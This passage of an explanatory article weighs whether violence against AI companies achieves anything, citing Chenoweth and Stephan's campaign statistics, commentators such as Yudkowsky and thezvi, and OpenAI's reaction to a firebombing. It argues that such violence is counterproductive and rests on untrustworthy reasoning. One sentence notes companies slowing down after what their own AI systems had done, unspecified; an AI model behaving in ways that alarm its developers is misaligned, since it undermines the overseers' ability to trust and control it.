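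Violence may also damage the cause. Yudkowsky cited studies finding that people think less of groups they hear called violent. One reader objected that successful violent groups frighten people out of calling them violent, and that no researcher wants to publish a paper showing that violence works. Another replied that what matters is whether violence achieves its goals, and doubted that Hamas had brought Palestinian independence closer. The best-known figures on whether violence achieves its goals come from the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, mostly against governments or occupying armies. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. Movements may turn violent because their chances are already poor, which would explain part of the difference. The figures also describe organized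 campaigns with many members, and a lone attacker has far fewer resources.

Stanford sociologist Doug McAdam told Duffy that a violent fringe can make a movement's moderates more credible, and that the campaign against AI was gaining visibility and leverage. But the attack also gave companies a reason to blame their critics. Within days, OpenAI's head of global policy said that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, publicly objected to treating all critics as "doomers", though he later softened his view of his colleague's remarks. When the companies started talking about slowing down, five months after the attack, their leaders cited what their own AI systems had done.

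The remaining reply is that the reasoning itself is untrustworthy, which is why Yudkowsky would forbid such acts even when they seem right. Of the three replies, only this one would still restrain someone who had convinced himself that an attack would work. The blogger thezvi holds that everyone will probably die and that political violence is never acceptable, and these views are consistent. But he expects it to become harder to tell people how bad the situation is without encouraging attacks.

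To get from the argument that AI may kill everyone to a firebombing, a person also has to believe that the attack will reduce the danger, that no peaceful way remains, and that he can rely on his own judgment of both. Panic makes it easier to believe that time has run out. Isolation removes the people who would disagree, as it may have done for the Zizians, whose alleged victims had nothing to do with AI companies. Illness can have both effects, and if Moreno-Gama was ill, as his lawyer says, his case is weak evidence of how the argument affects healthy people.

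Coxon thought that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, and few people hold a more frightening view. He had colleagues who took him seriously and a job he could resign from, and his posts got more than 170 million views within a week. Platformer similarly argues that people who think they can restrain AI companies through votes and laws are much less likely to turn to violence. OpenAI's leaders say they want democratic oversight, but the company lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety rules on the largest AI models.
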